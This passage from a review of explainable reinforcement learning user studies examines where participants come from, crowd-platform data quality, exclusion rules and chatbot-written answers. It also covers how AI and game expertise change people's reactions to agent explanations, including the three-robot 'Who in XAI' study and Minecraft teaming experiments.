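Three more papers report tests with crowd workers. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang and colleagues used selected examples of a simulated car's driving to teach people the car's objective. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan and colleagues tested the *Frogger* rationales described earlier with workers recruited through TurkPrime, a service for running studies on MTurk. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a smaller study of StarCraft II, in which people also wrote their own explanations.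 The table lists these tests and the one in Pittsburgh.

| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | 40 from the University of Pittsburgh | Judge whether saliency maps match a clip, then predict the agent's next move | 61.0% correct on matching, where guessing gives 50%; on prediction, 58.0% with saliency maps and 56.5% with screenshots, not a significant difference |
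| Huang and colleagues, main study | 191 from MTurk, 161 kept | Pick out the car's driving style from four options in new situations | The best way of choosing examples beat one that assumes people reason perfectly (p = 0.025) |
| Huang and colleagues, two follow-ups | 33 and 63 from MTurk, 28 and 53 kept | The same | Chosen examples beat random ones only after the researchers made sure that they covered every driving strategy (p = 0.049) |
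| Ehsan and colleagues, first test | 128 through TurkPrime | Rate three reasons for each of five moves | Generated reasons rated above random ones and below the best human ones |
| Ehsan and colleagues, second test | 65 others through TurkPrime | Compare two styles of generated reason | 48 people had more confidence in an agent that took the whole screen into account, and 15 in one that looked only at its surroundings |
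| *Distal Explanations* | 30 from MTurk; the researchers report omitting six | Predict the agent's next action and explain its behaviour in writing | 240 written explanations, which the researchers classified by content |

Ehsan and colleagues also had 60 other people play *Frogger* and explain their moves aloud. Those people supplied the examples the system learned from but did not test any explanations, so adding them to the sample would make the evaluation look larger than it was.

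### Cost, speed and control

Crowd workers cost less per person than laboratory participants, mainly because researchers ask for less of their time, but in these studies they earned more per hour. Anderson and colleagues paid laboratory participants $20 for a two-hour session, or $10 an hour. Madumal and colleagues paid MTurk workers the equivalent of $12.75 an hour. Singh and colleagues paid Prolific workers $12 an hour plus a 50-cent bonus, or about $4.70 for a person who took the median time of 21 minutes. Payments to participants totalled about $2,480 in the laboratory study, $1,020 in the MTurk study and $330 in the Prolific study, before any platform fees.

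The larger saving is probably in the researchers' own time, since they don't have to book rooms, run the tutorial or sit through the sessions. None of these three papers reports how many hours the researchers spent or how many days recruitment lasted, so the evidence on speed is indirect. The best example comes from Huang and colleagues, who noticed after the first rounds of testing that people who had seen the car handle a situation in only one way expected it to do so every time. They changed how they chose examples and recruited 63 more workers to test the new version. A third round on a campus might well have meant waiting for another term.

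Such quick follow-ups can weaken a comparison. Huang and colleagues compared the new groups with groups they had recruited earlier, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. The participants they kept had an average age of 37.0 in the main study, 33.3 in the first follow-up and 34.4 in the second. In the comparison of chosen with random examples, everyone who saw the chosen examples came from the second follow-up, and everyone who saw the random ones came from the first. The p-value was 0.049, so a small difference between the two batches of workers could be enough to produce the result. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the result might not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

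A laboratory allows longer and more demanding tests, whereas someone at home can close the browser at any point. Participants in Anderson's laboratory study made 14 decisions. Ehsan and colleagues limited their *Frogger* task to five moves because more moves made it much more tiring in a trial with 12 people. The two tasks are not equivalent, since each *Frogger* move also required 12 ratings and a written comment. In each of Huang's three rounds, about one worker in six failed a simple check question about what they had just watched.

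Online studies can use software to recover some of the control that a supervised session provides. After the training phase, Madumal and colleagues asked workers to identify the agent's actions, and ended the experiment for those who couldn't. But software usually just removes people who fail a quiz, while a supervisor can notice that someone is confused and explain the rules again.

None of these studies shows directly that one source gives better results than another. Singh's Prolific participants trusted the agent more after an explanation and Madumal's MTurk workers did not, but the agents, games and explanations also differed. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to give the same test to students and crowd workers.

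### Age and experience with games

Crowd samples cover a wide range of ages. The Prolific participants were between 19 and 73, with an average age of 41, and the oldest person in Ehsan's first test was 68. Anderson and colleagues did not ask for age, though they name it as one factor that might affect how people understand a game. Their student sample was presumably much younger. A wide age range does not make a crowd sample representative, because crowd workers are people who have signed up to do paid tasks on a computer, and a sample with an average age of 41 can still include very few people over 65.

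Most of these agents play games, so participants' familiarity with games deserves more attention than it gets. The gamers in Anderson's study were spread evenly over the four conditions, so they did not bias the comparison. But only 27 participants were not gamers, about seven in each condition, which is too few to tell whether the explanations helped non-gamers.

The workers in Madumal and colleagues' study rated their experience of games at 3.4 out of 5 on average, and their experience of StarCraft II at 2.0. Those with more StarCraft experience did not score significantly better. The researchers suggest this is because their version of the game, in which the agent had only four actions, differed from the standard one. Another possibility is that too few workers knew the game well for a difference to appear.

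Knowing a game can even make the agent harder to predict. In one scenario of the *Ms. Pac-Man* study, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards a row of dots. Of the people who saw ordinary screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry, as a human player might, but it went down. Of those who saw saliency maps, 60% predicted this correctly, because the maps showed that the dots influenced the decision. This is not a general result, since the maps helped significantly in only two of the ten scenarios and did significantly worse than screenshots in one, but it shows how an explanation can correct expectations that people have from playing the game themselves. People who had never played would have had fewer such expectations to correct, so the maps might have made less difference to them.

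Researchers can reduce this problem by inventing a game. Anderson's team built their own, and Singh's team invented coffee recipes with ingredients such as lava so that participants could not guess the answer from common sense. Invented tasks are less realistic, however, because an operator normally knows a good deal about the agent's job.

Universities can also be convenient for finding people with a particular skill. *CausalXRL* used a graduate student email list to recruit eight people who had played strategy games for more than seven years and for over 1,000 hours on average. It paid them $8 an hour, the lowest rate among these studies. Their experience suited them to judging an agent that plays such a game, but older or less educated players may have different questions about the agent.

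### Have researchers moved from students to MTurk to Prolific?

Studies with students and studies on MTurk overlap in time, so the dates only loosely fit a shift from students to MTurk and then to Prolific. The earliest of these papers, by Huang and colleagues, used MTurk, and the student study by Greydanus and colleagues appeared some months later. In 2019 researchers were publishing results from both kinds of sample, and *CausalXRL* shows that they have continued to recruit at universities since then.

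There is slightly more evidence for the later part of the sequence, from MTurk to Prolific. The MTurk studies here date from 2017 to 2020, while the two Prolific studies, Singh and colleagues' and *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, date from 2025 and 2026. But these few papers were not chosen to be representative, and including a few different ones could make the pattern vanish or look much stronger.

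A shift towards Prolific is plausible, but so far only these examples suggest it. The closest thing to a general statement is Bekkemoen's description of crowd workers as the typical participants in XRL, which covers the field at only one time. Documenting a trend would require taking a systematic sample of user studies of agents and counting where their participants came from each year.

### Who is missing

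The students and crowd workers in these studies were mostly in the United States. Oregon State and Pittsburgh are American universities. Madumal's main study admitted only people in the US, and 93% of the participants in Ehsan's first test said they were from there. Singh and colleagues give their participants' ages and genders but not their countries. The tests were in English, and the crowd studies also required a computer and some free time. The researchers did not choose participants for their knowledge of the agent's task, except for the strategy players in *CausalXRL*, so the results provide little evidence about pilots, nurses or warehouse staff who might one day work with an agent.

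In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman reviewed more than 200 user studies from across explainable AI (XAI). Most had sampled only Western populations, but the researchers still drew conclusions about people in general. Most of the literature reviews that Peters and Carman examined did not mention the problem either.

This matters because people in different parts of the world may want different things from an explanation. Peters and Carman cite psychological research suggesting that people in many Western countries tend to explain behaviour by internal causes, such as character, beliefs or wishes, while people in many non-Western countries give more weight to the situation and to relationships with others. These are averages over large, varied populations and predict little about any one person.

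One experiment in that literature comes close to a user study of an agent. In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng (1994) showed American and Chinese students animations of fish swimming in relation to a group. The Americans were more inclined to attribute a fish's movement to the fish itself, and the Chinese students to the surrounding group. When the animations showed physical objects, the two groups of students did not differ in this way.

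An agent moving around a game screen could be like either kind of animation. Cultural differences in explaining behaviour may well carry over if people regard the agent as a creature with aims, but perhaps not if they regard it as a mechanism. Some participants clearly regard it as a creature. One person in Anderson's study wrote that the AI "appears to be afraid of what might happen". The researchers may have encouraged this, since their tutorial compared saliency maps to the AI's eyeballs.

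This difference could matter for how explanations are designed. Madumal and colleagues built their explanations around the agent's goal, such as destroying enemy units, partly because earlier psychological research found that goals are especially important in explaining actions. Someone who looks first to circumstances might prefer to hear what the enemy was doing. A study confined to the US can't show whether the same explanation would work as well elsewhere.

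The idea that people from different cultures respond differently to AI explanations is mostly inference so far. The psychological evidence is about how people explain the behaviour of other people, and occasionally of animated fish, and very little of it concerns AI. Peters and Carman describe the responses of culturally diverse users to XAI as a gap in knowledge. Filling that gap would require giving the same explanations to large enough groups in several countries, in their own languages. In Ehsan's first test, 7% of the participants came from India, which is about nine people and far too few to compare with the roughly 119 from the United States.

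## Can answers from crowd platforms be relied on?

In recent comparisons, answers from Prolific were mostly usable, while answers from ordinary MTurk workers often were not. Most of the crowd studies of agents in the previous section used MTurk. But they date from 2017 to 2020, and the quality of MTurk data seems to have fallen since then, so the recent comparisons are only indirect evidence about the quality of those studies' data.

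### How a crowd study runs

A researcher posts a task with a short description, a fixed payment and an estimate of how long it takes. The researcher can restrict who may take part, commonly by country, number of earlier tasks and approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past submissions that researchers and other clients accepted. On MTurk, researchers can also admit only "Masters", workers whom Amazon selects for good performance. A worker accepts the task, follows a link to the survey, gives consent and submits the answers. The researcher then either approves the submission, and the worker is paid, or rejects it, which lowers the worker's approval rate.

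Screening participants by what they say about themselves can fail badly. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* describes an attempt to recruit twins online in which most of the pairs turned out not to be twins. Studies that recruit experienced gamers, or people who have never studied machine learning, often screen for them in the same way.

Workers who receive a fixed payment earn more per hour by finishing faster. In the larger of two studies in *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020), MTurk workers were paid $8.50 for about 50 minutes, or $10.20 an hour. Someone who finished in half the time would have earned $20.40 an hour. This is a poor incentive for studying an unfamiliar explanation, because workers earn nothing extra for reading it twice or asking the agent another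 question. The threat of having their work rejected does little to help, since a researcher can recognise gibberish but can't tell whether someone thought hard about a causal chain.

Bonuses for correct answers can make careful study worthwhile if people have a realistic chance of earning them. In the same study, participants made 12 predictions and received 50 cents for each correct one above ten, so they could earn at most an extra dollar. The average score was only about seven. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, by contrast, the bonus could be larger than the basic payment.

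### Checks and exclusions

A comprehension check tests whether a person understands the task. Madumal and colleagues used a quiz on the agent's actions, and paid $2 to those who failed it. An attention check tests whether a person is reading. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) gives a typical example: "Please mark strongly agree for this question." A person can pass an attention check and still misunderstand the task.

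Researchers use an exclusion rule to decide whose answers to leave out after the study. They may drop people who failed several checks, finished implausibly fast or wrote nonsense. They should choose the rule before they see the results. Otherwise they can try one rule after another until the results favour the explanation, perhaps without realising it. Many researchers don't check data quality at all. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) cites a review in which 55% of psychology studies with online experiments did not evaluate it. Among studies of agents, the one by Towers and colleagues (2025) had no attention checks.

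Suppose two groups of 60 people predict an agent's moves, choosing from four options each time, and only one group sees explanations. In each group, 20 people click at random and get 25% right. The other 40 get 70% right with explanations and 50% without. The group averages are then 55% and 42%, so the random clickers shrink the measured difference from 20 percentage points to 13.

Exclusions, like uneven dropout, can create a false difference between groups. Suppose an explanation is useless, and the group that sees it and the control group, with 40 people each, both average 50%, because half of each group get 70% right and the other half 30%. Participants also have to give reasons, and the researchers exclude anyone who writes only a word or two. People who see the explanation can borrow its wording, so none of them are excluded, but ten of the low scorers in the control group write "not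 sure" and are. The control group's average rises to 57% while the other group's stays at 50%, so the explanation appears to have done harm.

### The exclusions in *Distal Explanations*

In the smaller of the two studies, 30 MTurk workers watched an agent play StarCraft II. They saw causal explanations, explanations from an earlier method, or just a description of what the agent was doing. They then wrote their own explanations of new behaviour in eight rounds, producing 240 in all. The researchers omitted six people for very short or meaningless text. They do not state whether these six were among the 30, but 24 people would have written only 192 explanations, so the 30 must be the people who remained. The researchers had presumably recruited 36 and dropped one in six.

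This rule is harder to defend than usual because the study's results came from what people wrote. A person who had understood very little might honestly have written two words, and dropping such people makes the remaining explanations look more typical of human thinking than they are. The researchers sorted the explanations by content, and references to the agent's future actions came third, after its actions and the features of the game. One person, for example, wrote that the AI wanted barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". This finding led the researchers to design "distal" explanations, which mention a later action that the present one makes possible.

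The larger study compared distal explanations with causal ones and with no explanation. The researchers excluded 16 people and kept 90. Everyone saw all three conditions, each in a different scenario. The agent fought an enemy in the adversarial scenario and looked for a missing unit in the rescue scenario. In the collaborative scenario, participants chose their own actions to help the agent.

| Scenario | Correct with distal explanations | Correct with no explanation |
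|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 60% | 38% |
| Rescue | 80% | 62% |
| Collaborative | 81% | 46% |

All three differences were significant. Distal explanations beat causal ones significantly only in the collaborative scenario (81% compared with 50%).

The paper gives the total number of people dropped, 16, but not how many came from each condition. In the worst case, all 16 would have seen the distal explanation in the collaborative scenario and guessed among the three possible actions. Including them would lower the score from 81% to about 64%, still well above 46%. In the rescue scenario, the same assumption would lower the score from 80% to 64% and remove nearly all of the benefit. However, it is very unlikely that all 16 came from one group.

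### Comparing the platforms

*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) is the clearest recent comparison of crowd platforms. Kay gave participants 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. Kay recruited 100 people from Prolific, 100 from a similar service called Connect, 400 from MTurk without filters, and 600 from MTurk filtered to those who had completed over 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%.

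The correlations were significantly negative for 21 of the 27 pairs on Connect and 23 on Prolific. In both MTurk samples, 26 of the 27 were significantly positive. Random answers would have produced correlations near zero, so many MTurk workers were probably choosing much the same answer to every question, which is called straightlining.

Kay then excluded everyone who had answered too fast, given the same answer to more than half of the survey questions in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This removed 47% of the unfiltered MTurk sample and 61% of the filtered one. The table shows the results for four of the pairs.

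| Pair of statements | Prolific | MTurk, no filters | After exclusions | MTurk, filtered | After exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk a lot / rarely talk | −0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Many friends / a loner | −0.50 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| Extrovert / introvert | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Sleep soundly / sleep badly | −0.66 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

In the filtered sample, people with many friends were significantly more likely to call themselves loners before the exclusions, but significantly less likely afterwards. A researcher could report either result from the same survey. Even the result after the exclusions is far from the −0.50 on Prolific.

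Kay's checks removed a larger share of workers with high approval rates than of unfiltered workers, so clients evidently approve a lot of careless work. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, also found that approval rates are a poor guide to reliability. In 2024 they tested 1,331 MTurk workers by asking the same questions twice in different words and adding simple sums and common-sense items. Workers with approval rates of at least 95% failed many of these checks and answered unreliably, as did workers recruited without a filter, but Masters almost never failed a check.

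Madumal and colleagues required both Masters status and a 95% approval rate for their study of 90 people. Their sample was probably better than most from MTurk, and the Masters requirement is probably the reason. But there are relatively few Masters, and they have done a great many studies, so they may not respond to an explanation as a newcomer would.

Prolific participants do not always provide good data. OConnel and colleagues (2025) classed 43% of 345 Prolific participants as giving high-quality data, compared with 10% of 354 on MTurk. These percentages depend heavily on how strict the criteria are, but the gap between the platforms is again large. Commercial interests complicate some of the older evidence. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) tested about 4,000 people and found that, without filters, only Prolific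 provided good data on attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability. Some of these researchers worked for Prolific. OConnel and colleagues note that CloudResearch, the company that runs Connect, sponsored a reply more favourable to MTurk.

### Answers written by language models

Crowd workers can now give a survey question to a chatbot and paste in its answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated how often this happens by surveying 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They looked at records of how participants entered their text and asked them whether they had used AI, but could not confirm any individual case. In the standard five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk of using AI. They suspected 2% in a ten-minute version on Prolific, and nobody in a version that asked people not to use AI.

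On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Some of these people may have been working together. If so, their answers were not independent, and the effective sample was smaller than the number of submissions.

The participants suspected of using a chatbot wrote longer answers (a median of 31 words, compared with 12). Their answers covered four themes instead of one and were more alike. These participants were also less likely to pass a comprehension check (67% compared with 91%), although every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. They may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Their opinions differed significantly from other participants' on six of nine multiple-choice questions.

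Not all of these differences can be attributed to language models, because the comparison is largely between two platforms. In Xu and Malkin's study, 41 of the 46 suspected participants came from MTurk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. MTurk had problems with careless answers long before chatbots. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, their minimum estimate of language model use fell to 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now useless, with one-word or irrelevant answers to open questions.

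Some AI systems can operate a web browser and complete a whole survey without help. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants, but they collected the data before such systems were generally available, so this is weak evidence about surveys today. When Xu and Malkin tested such systems themselves, the systems often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), which reports an experiment on Prolific, describes its comprehension test as a major barrier to automated respondents. A difficult test may be a barrier, but the chatbots' success with Xu and Malkin's question suggests that an ordinary test would not stop automated respondents. Undisclosed automated answers are a separate issue from simulated participants that researchers use on purpose.

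### The case for crowd samples

Crowd workers vary more in age than most students do, and studies with them have reproduced some laboratory findings. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening* describes an example in which a cursor designed to make targets easier to select was faster than an ordinary cursor, both in the laboratory and with crowd workers.

Ratings can also be reliable if researchers choose the workers carefully. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), vetted workers judged video quality in five runs on each of two platforms, MTurk and Prolific. The clips' average ratings on the two platforms correlated at 0.94. This result is encouraging for studies of explanations but not a close parallel, because judging whether an explanation is complete is harder than judging whether a video looks blurred.

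Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, argue that collecting good crowd data takes a lot of work and expertise, and that a rigorous online study may cost no less than one in person. *Are We The Baddies?* argues that researchers who pay too little may be to blame for the poor data they get. MTurk allows payments of one cent per task, whereas Prolific requires at least $8 an hour. But low pay can't be the whole explanation, because Kay paid $1.15 on every platform and still got far worse answers on MTurk.

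Low pay may not save money. Kay cites *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas and colleagues, 2023), which found that each high-quality respondent cost $4.36 on MTurk and $1.90 on Prolific at the same basic rate of pay.

### Which results suffer most

Written answers are now the most vulnerable to chatbot use. Suppose 8% of the explanations in a study come from a chatbot and mention four themes each, while the rest mention one. The chatbot would then supply about a quarter of the themes researchers count. The texts in *Distal Explanations* predate ChatGPT, so they avoid this problem, but a repeat of the study today might not.

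Careless ratings are hard to detect because ratings have no right answer to check against. If every item is worded favourably, such as "the explanation was satisfying" and "I could anticipate the agent's next move", a participant who clicks "agree" on them all without reading looks like a satisfied user. Adding a few unfavourably worded items would reveal many of these participants.

Crowd workers' answers are more reliable when the task has right answers. Careless participants score close to chance, and if they are equally common in every condition, they make a real difference look smaller but do not create one. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) found that fraudulent respondents can weaken experimental effects in this way. A clear improvement in prediction is therefore fairly convincing even from a noisy sample, but a finding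 of no improvement may only mean that too few participants were trying.

Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to try, but it also rewards those who get correct answers from a chatbot. If the explanation is text that contains the answer, a participant can paste it into a chatbot and score well without understanding the agent.

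## Do participants understand machine learning, and does it change the results?

Researchers often don't know whether the people who test their explanations understand machine learning. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* found no sign that researchers had asked about participants' technical background in 107 of the 152 studies that tested only lay users. Background seems to affect the results. AI students and people without AI training interpreted the same explanations of an agent differently, and in a building game, explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse. It is much less clear whether knowing machine learning helps people work out an agent's goal or predict its next move.

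### Four kinds of knowledge

Papers use "expert" for people with quite different knowledge. *Unjustified Sample Sizes* counts anyone with a background in programming, IT, machine learning or computer science as a technical expert. In studies of agents, it helps to separate four kinds of knowledge.

- Machine learning. Someone who has studied reinforcement learning knows that an agent learns to collect reward. Shown the figures 6.39 for *right* and 4.78 for *up* in the grid world, they might recognise two forecasts of reward.
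- Programming. A programmer can follow a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, but may never have trained a model.
- The agent's domain. A doctor can tell whether an agent's treatment advice is sensible without knowing how the agent learned to give it.
- The game or interface. An experienced player doesn't have to think about the controls, which leaves more attention for an explanation.

When an agent plays a game, domain knowledge and game experience overlap only partly. For example, a StarCraft player knows the strategy of the full game, but that knowledge may be of little use in a research version with four actions.

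Each kind of knowledge can affect results differently. Familiarity with rewards should make reward bars easier to read, while familiarity with *Ms. Pac-Man* led some people to expect the agent to chase a cherry as a human player might. Screening for one kind leaves the others uncontrolled. Anderson and colleagues excluded people with AI training, but about half of their participants were studying engineering. Many of these students could presumably program, and they were probably more comfortable with charts and numbers than the average adult.

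### Self-ratings, degrees and quizzes

The easiest way to measure knowledge is to ask participants to rate it themselves, usually from 1 to 5, but they have no common standard for doing so. A student who has just passed a reinforcement learning exam may choose 3 because they have met researchers who know far more, and so may someone who has read a few articles about chatbots. People may also exaggerate or hide what they know to get into a paid study.

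Errors in self-rated expertise make differences between experts and novices look smaller. Suppose an explanation raises the accuracy of people trained in machine learning by 20 percentage points and does nothing for anyone else. If a quarter of the self-rated experts are really novices, and a quarter of the self-rated novices are really experts, the explanation will appear to help experts by 15 points and novices by 5, a difference of 10 points instead of the true 20.

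A degree or job title is easier to verify but is weak evidence of particular skills, since a computer science graduate may have specialised in computer networking and a biologist may train machine learning models every day.

A quiz is the best of the three because it tests knowledge directly, as long as its questions cover what the explanation requires. If participants need to know what a Q-value is, a quiz on programming won't show who knows that. Online participants can also look up the answers. A quiz is better at confirming that people know something than that they don't, since anyone can choose wrong answers on purpose.

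### AI students and crowd workers judge the same robots

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) used all three approaches to compare people with and without a background in AI. The AI group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a large American university. They had already sat exams on reinforcement learning. The other group was 83 MTurk workers in the United States.

Everyone took a test of computer science and AI that the researchers wrote with the course's teaching staff, rated their own knowledge of programming and AI, and said whether they had ever taken an AI class. To qualify, students needed at least 4 out of 5 on the test and a self-rating of at least 3 for AI. Workers had to rate themselves at 1, "no knowledge", for both subjects and to have taken no AI classes. Ehsan and colleagues report that the groups differed significantly in knowledge (p < 2.2 × 10<sup>−16</sup>),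 but this was bound to happen because they had selected participants for that difference.

Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet, relying on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos, one success and one failure for each of three robots. All three robots were controlled by the same trained agent and made identical moves, so they differed only in what they said or displayed.

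- The rationale robot gave reasons in everyday language, which came from a model trained on human explanations.
- The action robot only announced its moves, for example "I will move right".
- The number robot displayed the agent's Q-values for the current state. Nothing on the screen identified them as Q-values or showed which number belonged to which move.

Participants then ranked the robots from first to third on five qualities and explained each ranking in writing. In the table, "tied" means the difference was not statistically significant, though groups of this size could still have a modest preference that the test did not detect.

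| Quality | AI students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Rationale first; action and number tied | Rationale and action tied; number last |
| Friendliness | Rationale, action, number | Rationale, action, number |
| Intelligence | Rationale, number, action | No significant preference |
| Willingness to give a second chance | Rationale first; action and number tied | Rationale and action tied; number last |
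| Understandability | Rationale, action, number | Rationale and action tied; number last |

The groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the rationale robot. Overall, the crowd workers had 1.99 times the students' odds of ranking the action robot higher, and the students had 2.15 times the workers' odds of ranking the number robot higher (p < 0.001 for both). These two differences are largely the same finding, because each person ranked only three robots. If both groups rank the rationale robot equally, the group that ranks the action robot higher has to rank the number robot lower.

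The differences on individual qualities are less certain. Eight of the 15 comparisons between the groups had p-values below 0.05, but the lowest was 0.005. If these values are uncorrected, none would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003.

### How each group read the numbers

In their written answers, many students took the numbers as a sign of mathematical reasoning, and so of intelligence and reliability. Some believed they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot. Only a small minority worked out that each number stood for a possible move and that the robot chose the highest. Even fewer recognised a connection with rewards, although the students had recently taken exams on the subject. The students still had nearly nine times the workers' odds of ranking the number robot higher for understandability.

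Some crowd workers also thought the robot that gave numbers was intelligent, but their reason was that they couldn't understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision. These reactions probably explain why the workers had no overall favourite for intelligence, even though they put the number robot last for everything else. Careless answering is a less likely explanation, because the same workers had clear preferences about friendliness.

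Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. This is partly unfair to the students, who were right that the numbers came from the robot's decision process. One sensibly said that the numbers would be the most useful output for debugging if they knew what the numbers meant. A Q-value shows a developer which moves the agent nearly chose, though not why it expects more reward from one move than another. The clearer mistake was to think that the number robot was more intelligent or reliable than the action robot, when both made the same moves.

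The crowd workers made a similar mistake about the action robot. Several found it reassuring that the robot did what it said it would do, and took its short, businesslike statements as a sign that it knew what it was doing. But the software chose each statement to match the move, so the robot would have announced "I will move right" in the same way even if moving right took it into the lava.

Both groups preferred the robot whose rationales had the weakest connection to the agent's decisions. These rationales were designed to sound plausible, and the agent did not use them to choose its moves. The robot was also the only one with a sense of humour, and at one point declared that it was "biwinning" at life. Some participants said they felt connected to it and wanted it to succeed. The rankings therefore don't show how much participants valued its reasons and how much they liked its personality.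 The researchers could have separated the two by adding a robot that gave the same reasons without the jokes.

### Was it the AI training?

The two groups differed in more than AI knowledge. The students could also program and the workers could not, so either programming skill or AI knowledge could account for the results. The students were also all taking the same course at one university, while the workers did paid tasks online. The groups were similar in other ways. All the participants were adults aged 25 or under, and the groups had similar levels of education. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites evidence that gender affects which explanations people prefer, but the proportions of women were close (39% of students and 46% of workers).

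Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not randomly assign people to have an AI background, and recommend randomised trials. A simple trial would give half the novices a short lesson on Q-values before showing all of them the robots. Comparing AI students with students of other subjects at the same university would also help, though students who choose an AI course may already like numbers.

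Ehsan and colleagues describe some views in the written answers as common and others as rare but mostly don't give counts, so readers can't tell how many students overrated the numbers. Participants also didn't have to predict a move or find a fault, so the study shows how background affected their impressions but doesn't test whether the students understood the agent better.

Two related papers do not provide independent support. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) raised the question after hints in earlier studies that people with and without a computing background differed in how understandable they found an AI system and how confident they were in it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) discusses the same three-robot experiment and warns that a dishonest designer could exploit people's faith in numbers by displaying false ones.

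In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), people rated explanations of a robot's actions. Some explanations were technical and used Q-values, while others gave the robot's probability of success. Self-rated experts and non-experts in machine learning both preferred the probabilities, but the preference was much stronger among the non-experts. The experts gave higher ratings to explanations that stood alone, while the non-experts gave higher ratings to counterfactual ones.

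These results are compatible with those of *The Who in XAI*. The AI students in that study liked the number robot more than the crowd workers did, but they ranked it above the action robot only for intelligence, and below the rationale robot for every quality. Neither study supports showing raw numbers to users just because those users are technical.

### When explanations slow experts down

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations improve people's performance. In the game Minecraft, a person and a software teammate built a house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. Both could gather materials, but only the person could build. The teammate used one small decision tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its own action. The second tree changed over the task's five phases.

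Paleja and colleagues compared two types of explanation with no explanation. One was a short phrase giving the result of the AI teammate's decision process. The other showed the teammate's decision trees with the active branches highlighted. These trees were the teammate's actual policy, so the explanation was complete and accurate, which is unusual. Any harm from showing the trees therefore can't be due to inaccuracy.

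In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each condition. Every two minutes, the recording stopped and they answered multiple-choice questions about the current situation, the teammate's way of making decisions and its likely next action. Explanations did not significantly change people's knowledge of the current situation, presumably because people could already see both players' views. Explanations did improve the higher levels of awareness, which are understanding why the teammate acts and predicting what it will do next.

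In the second experiment, people played Minecraft themselves. Novices performed better with explanations (p < 0.05), though the more complex ones could overload them (p < 0.05). Experts performed worse with explanations than without (p < 0.05). The relevant skill is presumably playing Minecraft, since a person can build a house quickly in the game without knowing machine learning.

Paleja and colleagues attribute the experts' decline to the attention the explanations required. Players had to control a character continuously with the keyboard and mouse while decision trees appeared at the bottom of the screen. Suppose a novice and an expert understand the explanations equally well, and each spends 30 seconds reading them over the whole game. Without explanations, the novice would waste 100 seconds fetching materials that the teammate was already collecting, and the expert would waste 20. If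 the explanations halve that wasted time, the novice saves 50 seconds, for a net gain of 20, while the expert saves only 10, for a net loss of 20.

Three studies could reach different results, each correct for the people tested, because they recruited differently. A study with equal numbers of these novices and experts would find no effect if it reported only the average. One that recruited through a gaming club would find that explanations are harmful, and one that recruited complete beginners would find that explanations help.

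The attention account is plausible, but the experiments don't prove it. The experts may instead have abandoned good plans of their own because of what the trees showed. Recording where players looked, or letting them hide the explanation, would help distinguish these possibilities. The first experiment can't settle this because its participants only watched. Paleja and colleagues kept the questions separate from the game because interruptions can spoil a player's performance. But people who understand a decision tree while watching a recording may have no time to use it while building a house.

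The two studies also concern different kinds of expertise. Ehsan and colleagues' students knew about AI, while Paleja and colleagues' experts were probably good at Minecraft. The results therefore need not conflict, even though the students valued extra technical information and the experts performed worse with it. An AI student who had never played Minecraft might understand the decision trees and benefit from them during the game.

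### Tests with a few specialists

Some tools are for developers, so it makes sense to test them on a few specialists. One is DQNViz, the tool for inspecting an agent that plays *Breakout*. According to Wells and Bednarz, developers can search an agent's training for patterns such as "repeating" and "hesitating", watch the corresponding video and see which parts of the neural network were most active. Three deep-learning experts tested DQNViz and used it to investigate what caused bad behaviour.

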